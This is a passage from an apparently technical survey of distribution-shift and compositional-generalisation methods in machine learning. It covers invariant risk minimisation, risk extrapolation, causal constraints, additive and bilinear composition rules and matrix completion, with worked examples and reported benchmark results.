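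The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues also propose a practical version, IRMv1. It makes $\Phi$ the whole predictor, fixes the classifier as multiplication by the number 1, and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient is nonzero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. The predictor is then not optimal there, and the penalty is positive. The weight $\lambda$ balances fitting the training data against satisfying the constraint.

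The small example shows how two environments can be enough. For a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ and squared error, the gradient is zero when

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0.$$

This can hold for two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero, so $b=0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. If $a=0$, the predictor always outputs zero and has a higher loss, so a large enough $\lambda$ leads to the causal answer, $Y=X_1$.

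Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models. The label is a linear function of hidden variables $Z_1$ plus noise that is independent of them. The input is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions and a linear representation of rank $r$ satisfies IRM's constraint in the training environments. It then satisfies the constraint in every environment that keeps the relation between $Z_1$ and the label, provided that there are at least about

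$$d-r+\frac dr$$

training environments and they are diverse enough. With $d=100$ and $r=10$, that is 100 environments. The diversity condition, called linear general position, roughly requires each environment to rule out some candidate solutions that the others leave open. Two random halves of one dataset fail it because they have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

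"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRM on a nonlinear problem, Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 87% accuracy in training and 17% at test, while IRM reached 71% in training and 67% at test. A model that saw only grey images got 73% at test. Both colours occur with both labels in training, so no group is missing and this is a subpopulation shift.

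### Penalising unequal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, ask for equal losses across environments instead of a shared optimal classifier. Their main method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks over the $m$ training environments:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}.$$

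At $\beta=0$ this is standard training, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal.

The word "extrapolation" comes from a related version that minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to one but some may be negative. If two environments have risks of 0.1 and 0.3, weights of $-1$ and 2 give 0.5. This is the risk in an imagined environment that differs from the first in the same way as the second does, but twice as much. If a predictor has the same risk in every training environment, the weighted sum equals that risk whatever the weights.

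According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), the paper that introduced V-REx argues that the method is more robust than IRM to covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) objects that V-REx has little theoretical justification and proposes a slightly different penalty based on the square root of the variance.

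Equal risks can also point to the wrong predictor. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the risk of $aX_1+bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b-1)^2+(b-1)^2\big]+b^2.$$

The risks in the two environments are equal only if $a=0$ and $b=1$, so V-REx with a large $\beta$ predicts $Y$ from its effect, $X_2$. Predicting from the cause gives a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the noise in $Y$ differs. V-REx therefore requires the unavoidable error to be similar across environments, whereas IRM does not.

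### What remains of the guarantee

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses classification in a simple model. The label produces invariant features, whose relation to it is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to it varies. The input is an invertible function of both. If that function is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training environments, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, it generally selects a predictor that also uses environmental features.

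A case with two environments and two environmental features shows why. Suppose each feature equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) times a strength, plus noise of variance one. In the first environment the strengths are 3 and 1, and in the second they are 1 and 3. Each feature's strength changes between environments, but their sum has strength 4 in both. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than one that leaves it out. In a new environment where both strengths are $-2$, the sum tends to have the opposite sign from the label.

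Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more negative result for the nonlinear case. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like a model from standard training everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so a finite dataset may not reveal the problem. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label in a sufficiently different test environment, the predictor can be wrong on almost every input. The same construction applies to V-REx and similar objectives. It proves that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Still, a small penalty is no evidence that a nonlinear model will work in a new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the possibilities well enough to exclude such solutions, standard training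 would do about as well as these objectives.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is more favourable to IRM. It finds that under covariate shift, IRM and standard training reach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. When some inputs are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, standard training stays biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, IRM can get within a squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the right predictor with a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

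The result assumes enough environments, so it does not contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues. For $n$ input dimensions and a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments must grow like $n^p$. A quadratic model with 100 inputs would need on the order of 10,000. In an experiment with a version of Colored MNIST where a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM had an error rate of 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while standard training had an error rate of 70%.

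The environments must also differ in the right ways. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model with $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant. If the environments are all alike in how the spurious features depend on the label, no amount of data identifies the invariant part. One sufficient condition for identifying it is that the differences between environments span all $d-k$ spurious dimensions. This takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. When that condition holds robustly, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

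$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how far apart they are. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the examples needed, while halving the number of environments only doubles them.

Even if the data determine the invariant part, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. If an unproved hardness assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them with that many. In simulations with 20 features, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These are worst cases, and the paper also lists conditions under which efficient methods work, such as when invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment.

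The guarantees therefore hold for linear and polynomial models with many suitably different environments. Waterbirds has two environments if each background is treated as one, and the standard models for it are deep networks.

### An environment with only one class

Withholding a group creates a different problem, which more data would not solve. If we remove the waterbirds on land from Waterbirds and treat the two backgrounds as environments, the water environment still contains both kinds of bird, but the land environment contains only landbirds.

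Suppose first that a bird's shape always reveals its type. As before, two rules fit the training data perfectly. One uses only the shape, and the other calls every bird on land a landbird and uses the shape only on water. Both are therefore optimal in each training environment and satisfy IRM's constraint, so IRM does not favour the shape-only rule.

The result is worse if shape is a noisy cue. Suppose that 90% of birds of each type look like their own type and 10% look like the other, whatever the background. Half the birds in the water environment are waterbirds, and at test time half the birds on each background are. The correct probabilities are then:

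| Background | Bird looks like | Probability of waterbird in training | Probability of waterbird at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Waterbird | 90% | 90% |
| Water | Landbird | 10% | 10% |
| Land | Waterbird | 0% | 90% |
| Land | Landbird | 0% | 10% |

A predictor that uses only shape now violates IRM's constraint. For a bird that looks like a waterbird, the optimal output is 90% in the water environment and 0% in the land environment, and no single classifier can give both. A representation that includes both background and shape satisfies the constraint, because its values never overlap between the environments, so one classifier can be optimal in both.

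Every predictor that satisfies the constraint must give each land image a 0% probability of showing a waterbird, because that is the only optimal output where all the birds are landbirds. IRM therefore misclassifies the whole missing group and excludes the shape-only predictor, which would classify 90% of that group correctly.

V-REx allows the shape-only predictor, whose cross-entropy loss is 0.325 in both environments. A predictor that uses shape on water and gives every bird on land a 72% chance of being a landbird also has the same loss in both environments. V-REx scores the two equally at any penalty strength, although the second calls every waterbird on land a landbird.

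The difficulty comes from the direction of prediction. As with the handwritten digits, $p(y\mid x)$ changes with the group frequencies even though $p(x\mid z)$ does not. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the same argument for text whose label influences its wording. They keep the classes equally common in all environments, so that $p(x\mid y)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ can both be stable. Giving more weight to the rarer class can achieve this balance if every environment contains both classes, but the land environment has no waterbirds.

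In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues say that without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined support of the training environments. They suggest that assuming a compositional structure for the classifier might help.

### Choosing the constraint from the causal graph

IRM and V-REx both aim to make the label independent of the environment once the learned features are known. Other methods make the features independent of the environment, either overall or within each class. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that the right choice depends on how the spurious attribute came to be correlated with the label. They assume that some hidden features of the input cause the label, and derive which independences those features satisfy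 in each case. In the simplest version of their causal graph, the results are:

| Relation between attribute and label | Causal features are independent of the attribute |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | Overall and within each class |
| The label influences the attribute | Within each class |
| A hidden common cause influences both | Overall, but generally not within each class |
| Both affect which examples enter the dataset | Within each class |

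The second and third rows differ because looking only at examples with the same label has opposite effects on the connection between the causal features and the attribute. If the label influences the attribute, the causal features are connected to the attribute only through the label, so holding the label fixed removes the connection. Holding it fixed creates a connection if a hidden common cause influences both the label and the attribute. For example, when an object has a positive label although its causal features make that unlikely, the hidden cause is more likely to be present, and so is the attribute it produces.

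Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint of this kind is valid in all four cases, so any method that always enforces the same one will fail on some datasets. If the causal features differ in frequency between environments, a method must also make the comparisons within each environment. In their method, CACM, the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM then penalises violations of the matching constraint.

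On small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in which lighting depended on the type of object, the correct constraint gave 85% accuracy and three incorrect ones gave 73–80%. On the original Waterbirds, with all four groups in training, worst-group accuracy was 66% for standard training, 61% for IRM, 69% for V-REx and 85% for CACM. All methods were tuned on validation data that resembled the test data. CACM had more information than standard training because it also used background labels and knowledge of the causal relation. A predictor must satisfy CACM's constraints to have the same risk under all the shifts considered, but satisfying them does not guarantee equal risk. The constraints also cannot remove the influence of an unrecorded spurious attribute.

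A constraint within each class also helps in the noisy example with a withheld group. All the waterbirds are on water, so only landbirds can be compared across backgrounds. On each background, 10% of landbirds look like waterbirds. The predictor that calls every bird on land a landbird gives landbirds two different outputs on water and only one on land, so it violates the constraint. Every function of shape and background that satisfies the constraint ignores the background. If the two environments are equally large, the best such predictor gives a 75% probability of "waterbird" to a bird that looks like one, and so correctly classifies 90% of the withheld group, waterbirds on land.

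This success depends on shape being equally reliable, but imperfect, on both backgrounds. If no landbird looked like a waterbird, the land images would not show how the predictor classifies waterbird shapes on land, and the wrong predictor would also satisfy the constraint.

### Recent evidence for and against

The most favourable recent results for IRM come from text classification. Grunenwald and colleagues compared it with standard training on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created spurious correlations in three ways: the label determined an added cue, a hidden variable influenced both cue and label, or the cue and label affected which examples entered the dataset. For example, they inserted the word "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews. When the label determined the word, the word matched the label in 70% of reviews in one training environment, 90% in the other and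 none at test. The table shows the percentage of test examples classified correctly.

| Source of the correlation | Method | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the cue | Standard training | 12 | 42 | 15 |
| | IRM | 67 | 80 | 73 |
| Hidden common cause | Standard training | 50 | 24 | 62 |
| | IRM | 64 | 70 | 69 |
| Selection of examples | Standard training | 54 | 76 | 21 |
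| | IRM | 72 | 84 | 70 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse, because it discarded cues that were still useful there. IRM also helped with a natural correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed that correlation at test time, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%.

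These experiments are close to the conditions of the linear theory. Training changed only a linear classifier on top of the fixed language model that encoded the texts. The environments were built to vary the strength of one known cue, and every combination of cue and label could occur in training. The results therefore concern subpopulation shift and provide little evidence about networks trained in full.

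The result for a hidden common cause is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the paper's separate search over penalty strengths, standard training scored higher than IRM in all twelve settings of this type. IRM's benefit was also smaller when the cue already had a meaning for the language model. With film actors' names as cues in reviews, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A strong penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

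Zhou and colleagues, whose theory stresses diverse environments, also found an advantage for IRM on images. On Waterbirds with a strong shared correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 68% for standard training, 74% for IRM and 79% for group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. When they removed the shared correlation, standard training scored 84%, IRM 86% and group DRO 87%. They attribute the gains to more diverse environments. But removing the correlation also made the background a weaker cue, which would explain why standard training gained the most.

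Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's creators, built DomainBed, a collection of domain-generalisation tests, to compare methods under the same tuning rules. They found that existing methods, including IRM, did not improve on carefully tuned standard training. Kaur and colleagues used the DomainBed code and also found no consistent advantage for IRM. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 50% accuracy against 31% for standard training, but 50% is no better than guessing between two classes. On small NORB, IRM was slightly better than standard training when lighting changed (67% against 66%) and worse when the viewing angle changed (76% against 79%).

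*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports newer DomainBed scores for related methods. With the same ResNet-50 network, average accuracy over four datasets was 59.8% for standard training, 58.1% for CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains, and 60.8% for Fishr, an extension of IRM. Standard training scored 61.9% with a small vision transformer, higher than either method scored with ResNet-50.

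Nguyen and colleagues suggest that requiring the same features to work in every domain can discard information that is useful in only some of them. They prove that adding domains never increases the information about the label that the best representation meeting this requirement can keep. On a version of MNIST with rotated and coloured digits, CORAL's accuracy rose and then fell as they added training domains while keeping the total number of images fixed. The drop from the peak was 2.6 points with a weak penalty and 7.9 points with the strongest one. This complicates the advice to collect more environments, because the assumption of a single shared predictor can fail in each new one, although the linear guarantees need many of them.

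## Known composition rules that fill in missing combinations

If we know how two attributes combine, we can often calculate the result for a pair that never occurred in training. Suppose a quantity $f$ depends on two attributes with two values each, and the training data give $f(1,1)=3$, $f(1,2)=5$ and $f(2,1)=4$. Under an additive rule, changing the first attribute from 1 to 2 always adds the same amount, so the missing entry is

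$$f(2,2)=5+4-3=6.$$

Under a multiplicative rule, the same change always multiplies $f$ by the same factor, so $f(2,2)=5\times 4/3\approx 6.67$. Both rules fit the three known entries exactly, so choosing between them requires an assumption beyond those entries.

A larger table can provide some evidence about which rule holds. If the second attribute has a third value, with $f(1,3)=8$ and $f(2,3)=9$, the additive rule still fits, while the multiplicative rule predicts 10.67 for $f(2,3)$. Even then, an interaction between the attributes could make the missing entry an exception.

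### Additive functions and connected graphs

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) studies functions of the form $f(z)=f_1(z_1)+\dots+f_m(z_m)$, where each $f_j$ can be any function of its own attribute. In one example, a model learns to predict lightning storms in cities on the US west coast and must then work on the east coast. The rainy season coincides with low temperatures in the west but less so in the east. The combinations of rain and temperature therefore differ, although each variable has a similar range on both coasts.

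For two attributes with a finite number of values, one can check the main condition by drawing a graph. Draw a node for each value of each attribute, and link two nodes if that pair of values occurs in training. If the graph is connected, meaning that the links lead from any node to any other, the training data determine an additive function on every combination. Here is a connected case:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
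|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Row 2 | ? | 6 | 9 |
| Row 3 | ? | ? | 12 |

Its graph is a single chain:

column 1 — row 1 — column 2 — row 2 — column 3 — row 3

We can find the entry for row 3 and column 1 by alternately adding and subtracting the known entries along the chain that connects them: $12-9+6-5+3=7$.

The next table also has five known entries, but its graph is disconnected:

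| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Row 2 | 4 | 6 | ? |
| Row 3 | ? | ? | 12 |

The known entries in rows 1 and 2 are all in columns 1 and 2, and the only known entry in row 3 is in column 3. Every row and column has a known entry, so no attribute value is new. But we can add 10 to the contribution of row 3 and subtract 10 from that of column 3 without changing any known entry. The data determine some sums of missing entries, such as $f(1,3)+f(3,1)=15$, but none of the four individual missing entries.

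Training on yellow apples and green bananas gives a disconnected graph, with one piece for each fruit, while Waterbirds without its fourth group gives a connected one. A connected graph can be sparse. Two attributes with 100 values each form 10,000 combinations, but 199 well-chosen ones are enough to determine an additive function. For ten attributes with ten values each, 91 well-chosen combinations out of ten billion are enough. Mahajan and colleagues describe exactly which combinations a training set determines, using a set they call the discrete affine hull.

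Dong and Ma's theorem also covers functions that fit the training data only approximately. Let $\tau$ be the largest possible ratio between the mean squared difference of two additive functions under the test distribution $q$ and their mean squared difference under the training distribution $p$. If one function is the truth and the other is the model, $\tau$ limits how much the model's error can grow. For two attributes,

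$$\tau\;\le\;\frac{2}{\lambda_2}\,\max_{j,t}\frac{q(z_j=t)}{p(z_j=t)}.$$

The maximum is infinite if the test contains an attribute value that never occurred in training. The number $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised signless Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair of values occurs. It is zero if the graph is disconnected, and small if only rare examples link its parts.

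For example, suppose each attribute has two equally common values and the attributes match in 95% of training examples, so $\lambda_2=0.1$. If the values are also equally common at test time, the test error can be at most 20 times the training error. With a 99% match, the limit rises to 100 times. A barely connected graph therefore guarantees little in practice unless the training error is tiny.

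If the true function is not quite additive, the bound becomes

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;4\tau\cdot\text{training error}+(8\tau+4)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of some additive function on an equal mixture of training and test data. With $\tau=20$, the bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 164. Because $\varepsilon$ includes errors on the unseen combinations, the training data cannot show how large it is.

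Dong and Ma prove similar results for attributes that vary continuously. If each pair of $d$ attributes follows a Gaussian distribution, and each attribute has the same distribution in training and test, then $\tau\le d/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix in training. For two attributes with a correlation of 0.9, $\lambda_{\min}=0.1$ and $\tau$ is again at most 20. If the correlation is perfect, there is no guarantee. Another version divides the attributes into two sets and allows any interaction within each set but none between them. The proof does not extend to three or more sets.

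The restriction to additive functions is essential. Dong and Ma show that an ordinary two-layer neural network can output exactly zero on all training inputs and arbitrarily large values on test inputs some distance away. They also trained two kinds of network on artificial data that followed an additive rule. One was the sum of two small networks, each given only one set of inputs, and the other was a single larger network given all of them. Their errors on the training distribution were almost equal, at 0.00100 and 0.00105. On new combinations, the additive network's error rose to 0.00118 and the unrestricted network's to 0.01235. The additive network had the advantage of matching the rule that generated the data.

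These results concern squared error, and Dong and Ma leave classification open. Additivity does not help with a part that never occurred in training. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) gives an example in which a model cannot predict the effect of a third intervention from two unrelated ones, even though the effects are additive in a hidden space.

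### Components with a known combining function

Parts of an image seldom simply add up, because objects can hide one another. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for this by separating the parts from the rule that joins them:

$$x=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big).$$

Each component function $\varphi_k$ turns the attributes of one part into an intermediate output, and the combining function $C$ assembles these outputs. In the paper's example, an image contains two sprites (simple shapes). $z_k$ lists the position, shape, size and colour of sprite $k$, $\varphi_k$ draws that sprite on its own canvas, and $C$ lays one canvas over the other. The model receives the true attributes and learns to produce the image, which is the reverse of image recognition.

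Their theorem concerns a model that uses the correct $C$ and reproduces the training distribution perfectly. Such a model is also correct on every combination of the sprites' configurations if the training images meet two main conditions:

- **Compositional support:** every configuration of each sprite occurs with at least some configuration of the other.
- **Sufficient support:** for each configuration of one sprite, the other sprite varies enough to reveal every part of it.

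The functions must also be smooth enough, and the training examples must fill a region in which all the attributes can vary slightly. The outputs of the model's component functions must also equal the true outputs at one training point.

The proof follows how the image changes when the attributes of one sprite change. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_k}=\frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k}\,\frac{\partial \varphi_k}{\partial z_k}.$$

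The training distribution determines the left-hand side, and knowing $C$ gives the form of $\partial C/\partial\varphi_k$. If the equations can be solved for $\partial\varphi_k/\partial z_k$ at every configuration, integrating from the known starting point recovers $\varphi_k$. Applying $C$ then gives the image for any pair of sprites. If $C$ is addition, $\partial C/\partial\varphi_k$ is the identity, and the method is a continuous version of the additive table calculation. The derivatives appear only in the proof, so the model can learn by ordinary supervised training.

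This argument needs the condition of sufficient support because one sprite can occlude another. If the front sprite covers a pixel of the rear one, changing the rear sprite does not change that pixel in the image, so the image contains no information about what is underneath. The training set therefore needs several images with the same rear sprite and the front sprite in different places, so that each pixel of the rear sprite is visible in at least one of them.

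Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem with 100,000 training images per experiment. They compared a single network that produces the whole image to a model that draws each sprite separately and then overlays them. The table gives $R^2$, the share of pixel variation that each model explains, averaged over five runs.

| Training images | Model | Combinations like those in training | All combinations |
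|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| | Known combining function | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One sprite fixed while the other varies | Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| | Known combining function | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Sprites with fairly similar attributes | Known combining function | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Sprites with very similar attributes | Known combining function | 0.867 | 0.589 |
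| One sprite fixed, some positions missing | Known combining function | 0.954 | 0.895 |

A negative $R^2$ means that a model's predictions are worse than always predicting the average image. The single network's score with random combinations shows that it could represent all the images, but it did not learn to recombine the sprites. The model with a known combining function learned to recombine them under several training patterns.

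It failed when the theorem's conditions were not met. When the two sprites always had very similar attributes, they overlapped so much that parts of the rear one were never visible. When positions were missing from training, the errors were concentrated at the horizontal positions that one sprite had never occupied. This is a failure on unseen attribute values, which knowing $C$ does not prevent.

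The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In another experiment, each sprite's canvas also included transparency. No training set can then meet the condition of sufficient support, because the colour of a fully transparent pixel doesn't affect the image. The model still scored 0.984 on familiar combinations and 0.979 on all combinations.

Requiring $C$ to be known is a strong assumption. If $C$ can be anything, every function of the attributes fits the formula, because each $\varphi_k$ could return its attributes unchanged and $C$ could compute the whole function. In the table with three known entries, choosing addition or multiplication as $C$ gives different answers. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that the combining function is approximately known for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music. For language, a model would have to learn it. An overlay also only approximates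 a photograph, since it leaves out shadows, reflections and changes such as a duck's legs becoming visible on land.

The theorem also assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly. Wiedemer and colleagues give no bound on the error for new combinations when the fit is slightly wrong, whereas Dong and Ma give one for additive functions. The theorem assumes labelled attributes as well. If the attributes are hidden, a model must first recover them, which requires further conditions even when the image is a sum of its parts.

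### Bilinear rules and matrix completion

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, generalise the multiplicative rule. They represent each attribute value by a vector, or embedding, and assume that the expected label is the inner product of two such vectors:

$$\mathbb E[y\mid z_1,z_2]=\langle u(z_1),v(z_2)\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(z_1)\,v_i(z_2).$$

A rule of this kind is bilinear because it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. One-dimensional vectors give the multiplicative rule. Two-dimensional vectors can represent every additive function, because $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$ is the inner product of $(f_1(z_1),1)$ and $(1,f_2(z_2))$. A two-dimensional bilinear rule therefore allows both 6 and 6.67 for the missing entry in the original table, as well as every other number, so more data is needed to determine the entry.

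How much more is a question of matrix completion, the problem of filling in a large table from some of its entries. Recommendation systems do this when they predict a user's rating of a film from other ratings. Classical results assume that entries are missing at random. Under compositional shift, a whole block may be missing:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}M_{11}&M_{12}\\ M_{21}&M_{22}\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{22}\text{ unknown}.$$

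The rank of a table is the smallest number of dimensions its vectors need. If $M_{11}$ has the same rank as the full table, then

$$M_{22}=M_{21}\,M_{11}^{+}\,M_{12},$$

where $M_{11}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if one exists. In the original table each block is a single number, and the formula gives $4\times\tfrac13\times5\approx6.67$. For a table of rank two, $M_{11}$ needs at least two rows and two columns. The additive three-by-three table from earlier has rank two, and the formula correctly finds its last entry:

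$$\begin{pmatrix}7&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\4&6\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}8\\9\end{pmatrix}=12.$$

This calculation uses eight known entries, whereas five can be enough if we know that the rule is additive.

Simchowitz and colleagues extend this idea to noisy labels, large or continuous sets of attribute values, and tables that are only approximately low-rank. They assume that the training data cover $M_{11}$, $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$ well, while test examples may come from any of the four blocks. Their covariance condition also requires the vectors to vary in $M_{11}$ in every direction in which they vary in the missing block, and to a comparable degree.

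An example shows why this second condition matters. Suppose the vector for each attribute value in $M_{11}$ is $(1,0)$, and the vector for each remaining value is $(1,2)$. The label is then 1 throughout the three known blocks and $1+2\times2=5$ in the missing one. A model that always predicts 1 has no training error but a squared error of 16 on the missing block. The second coordinate affects the label only in the missing block, like an unmeasured interaction between two chemical elements.

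The remaining condition concerns the table's spectrum, which measures how much each further dimension contributes. Earlier results for missing blocks required the contributions to stop or drop sharply after a certain number of dimensions, but in real data they usually fade gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the $i$-th eigenvalue of the vectors' covariance matrix in $M_{11}$ to shrink as slowly as

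$$\lambda_i\le C\,i^{-(1+\gamma)}\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

For standard training, they prove that the error on new combinations can become small if $\gamma>3$ and the weakest dimension of the learned vectors is not much weaker than the true one. They have no general way to ensure the second condition. Standard training can even fail when the true label is always 1. A model with two-dimensional vectors can assign $(1,0)$ to the values in $M_{11}$ and $(1,1)$ to the others. Every training prediction is then correct, but the model predicts 2 throughout the missing block.

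Their remedy trains the vectors in two stages:

1. Train vectors with more dimensions than the final model needs.
2. Use unlabelled examples from $M_{11}$ to estimate how much the vectors vary in each direction.
3. Keep only the strong directions, cutting where there is a clear relative gap between one eigenvalue and the next.
4. Train smaller vectors on labelled data, while also making them match the reduced model's predictions on $M_{11}$.

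In the example with the constant label, the superfluous coordinate is always zero in $M_{11}$, so the third step removes it. With this procedure, the guarantee holds for any $\gamma>0$. If the model keeps up to $r$ dimensions, the error remaining with enough data shrinks in proportion to $r^{-2\gamma}$. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the relevant quantities, including the number of first-stage dimensions and the complexity of the functions that produce the vectors.

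This guarantee accounts for finite samples, but it covers only one pattern of missing data. Training must include a block where every row occurs with every column, as well as the two blocks beside it. The connected chain in the additive example does not have this layout. Simchowitz and colleagues leave more general patterns for future work. The procedure also needs unlabelled examples in which the two attributes vary independently over $M_{11}$, which may be hard to obtain if the attributes are correlated in the world.

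Bilinear vectors can also help with some inputs outside the training range. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) rewrite a new input as a training example plus a difference. If similar differences occurred between other training examples, only the pairing of example and difference is new, and a bilinear model can try to predict its result. Under certain conditions, this turns extrapolation to unseen values into generalisation to unseen combinations. They apply the method to supervised learning and to imitation learning, where a model learns to act from demonstrations.

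### A necessary and sufficient condition

The rules so far combine attributes in a single step. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, considers tasks with several steps and what a network must learn at each step. Li describes both the task and the network as graphs of components, each a fixed function that turns some inputs into one output. The data contain complete inputs and outputs but no labels for the intermediate results. The task must have a correct graph in which every input a component receives at test time is one it also received in training.

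Li proves that a network generalises compositionally if it has three properties. Its graph has the same structure as a correct graph for the task. Its representation is unambiguous, meaning that on the training data each internal value in the network corresponds to only one value in the correct graph. Its representation is also minimal, meaning that the network has no more distinct internal values than the correct graph.

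In Li's example, the task is to compute $(x_1\oplus x_2)\oplus x_3$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Training covers all eight possible inputs except 100 and 110. A suitable network first computes $h$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$, then computes the output from $h$ and $x_3$. Training includes all four pairs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_3=1$, so it covers every case of the first step.

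For the input 100, the correct intermediate value is $1\oplus0=1$. The second step must then combine 1 with $x_3=0$, as it did for the training input 010. If $h$ is the same for both inputs, the network gives the correct answer. But the network could use separate internal values for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" and still fit all six training examples. The second step would then have to combine the value for "1 then 0" with $x_3=0$, a pair absent from training, and its output could be wrong. The network therefore must not store redundant distinctions. Merging the intermediate values 0 and 1 would cause errors in training, because the inputs 000 and 010 need different outputs.

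The general proof applies this argument to each component of the graph in turn, up to the final answer. If all the inputs to a component match values from training, its output does too. Li checked the result in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

Only the claim that these properties are necessary needs two further assumptions. The first is that the network predicts every training example correctly. Li defines compositional generalisation as "if all training predictions are correct, all test predictions are correct", so without this assumption a network that fails in training would count as generalising. The second is that a network can provably generalise only if each of its components received all its test inputs in training, "or an equivalent condition holds".

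With these assumptions, the proof of necessity is short. If the network generalises, it is correct on all examples, and its components receive only familiar inputs. Its own graph is therefore a correct graph for the task, and it trivially matches itself in structure and internal values. The result depends mostly on the assumption about familiar inputs, which Li justifies on the grounds that training data alone cannot distinguish compositional solutions from others.

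A model with built-in addition can provably fill in the cell at row 3, column 1 of the additive table, even though its adding step never received that pair of contributions in training. The theorem would wrongly exclude this model unless building in the addition rule counts as "an equivalent condition". The result is therefore more useful as a sufficient condition than as a limit on every possible guarantee.

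Li links the three properties to practical choices. The architecture determines the structure, varied training data help prevent ambiguity, and regularisation can remove redundant distinctions, for example by penalising the entropy of the internal values. Designers still need to know the task's structure, and the theory assumes that each component already works reliably on inputs like those in training. Li illustrates the condition on a SCAN task with the command "jump", but bases the conclusions on proofs rather than experiments.

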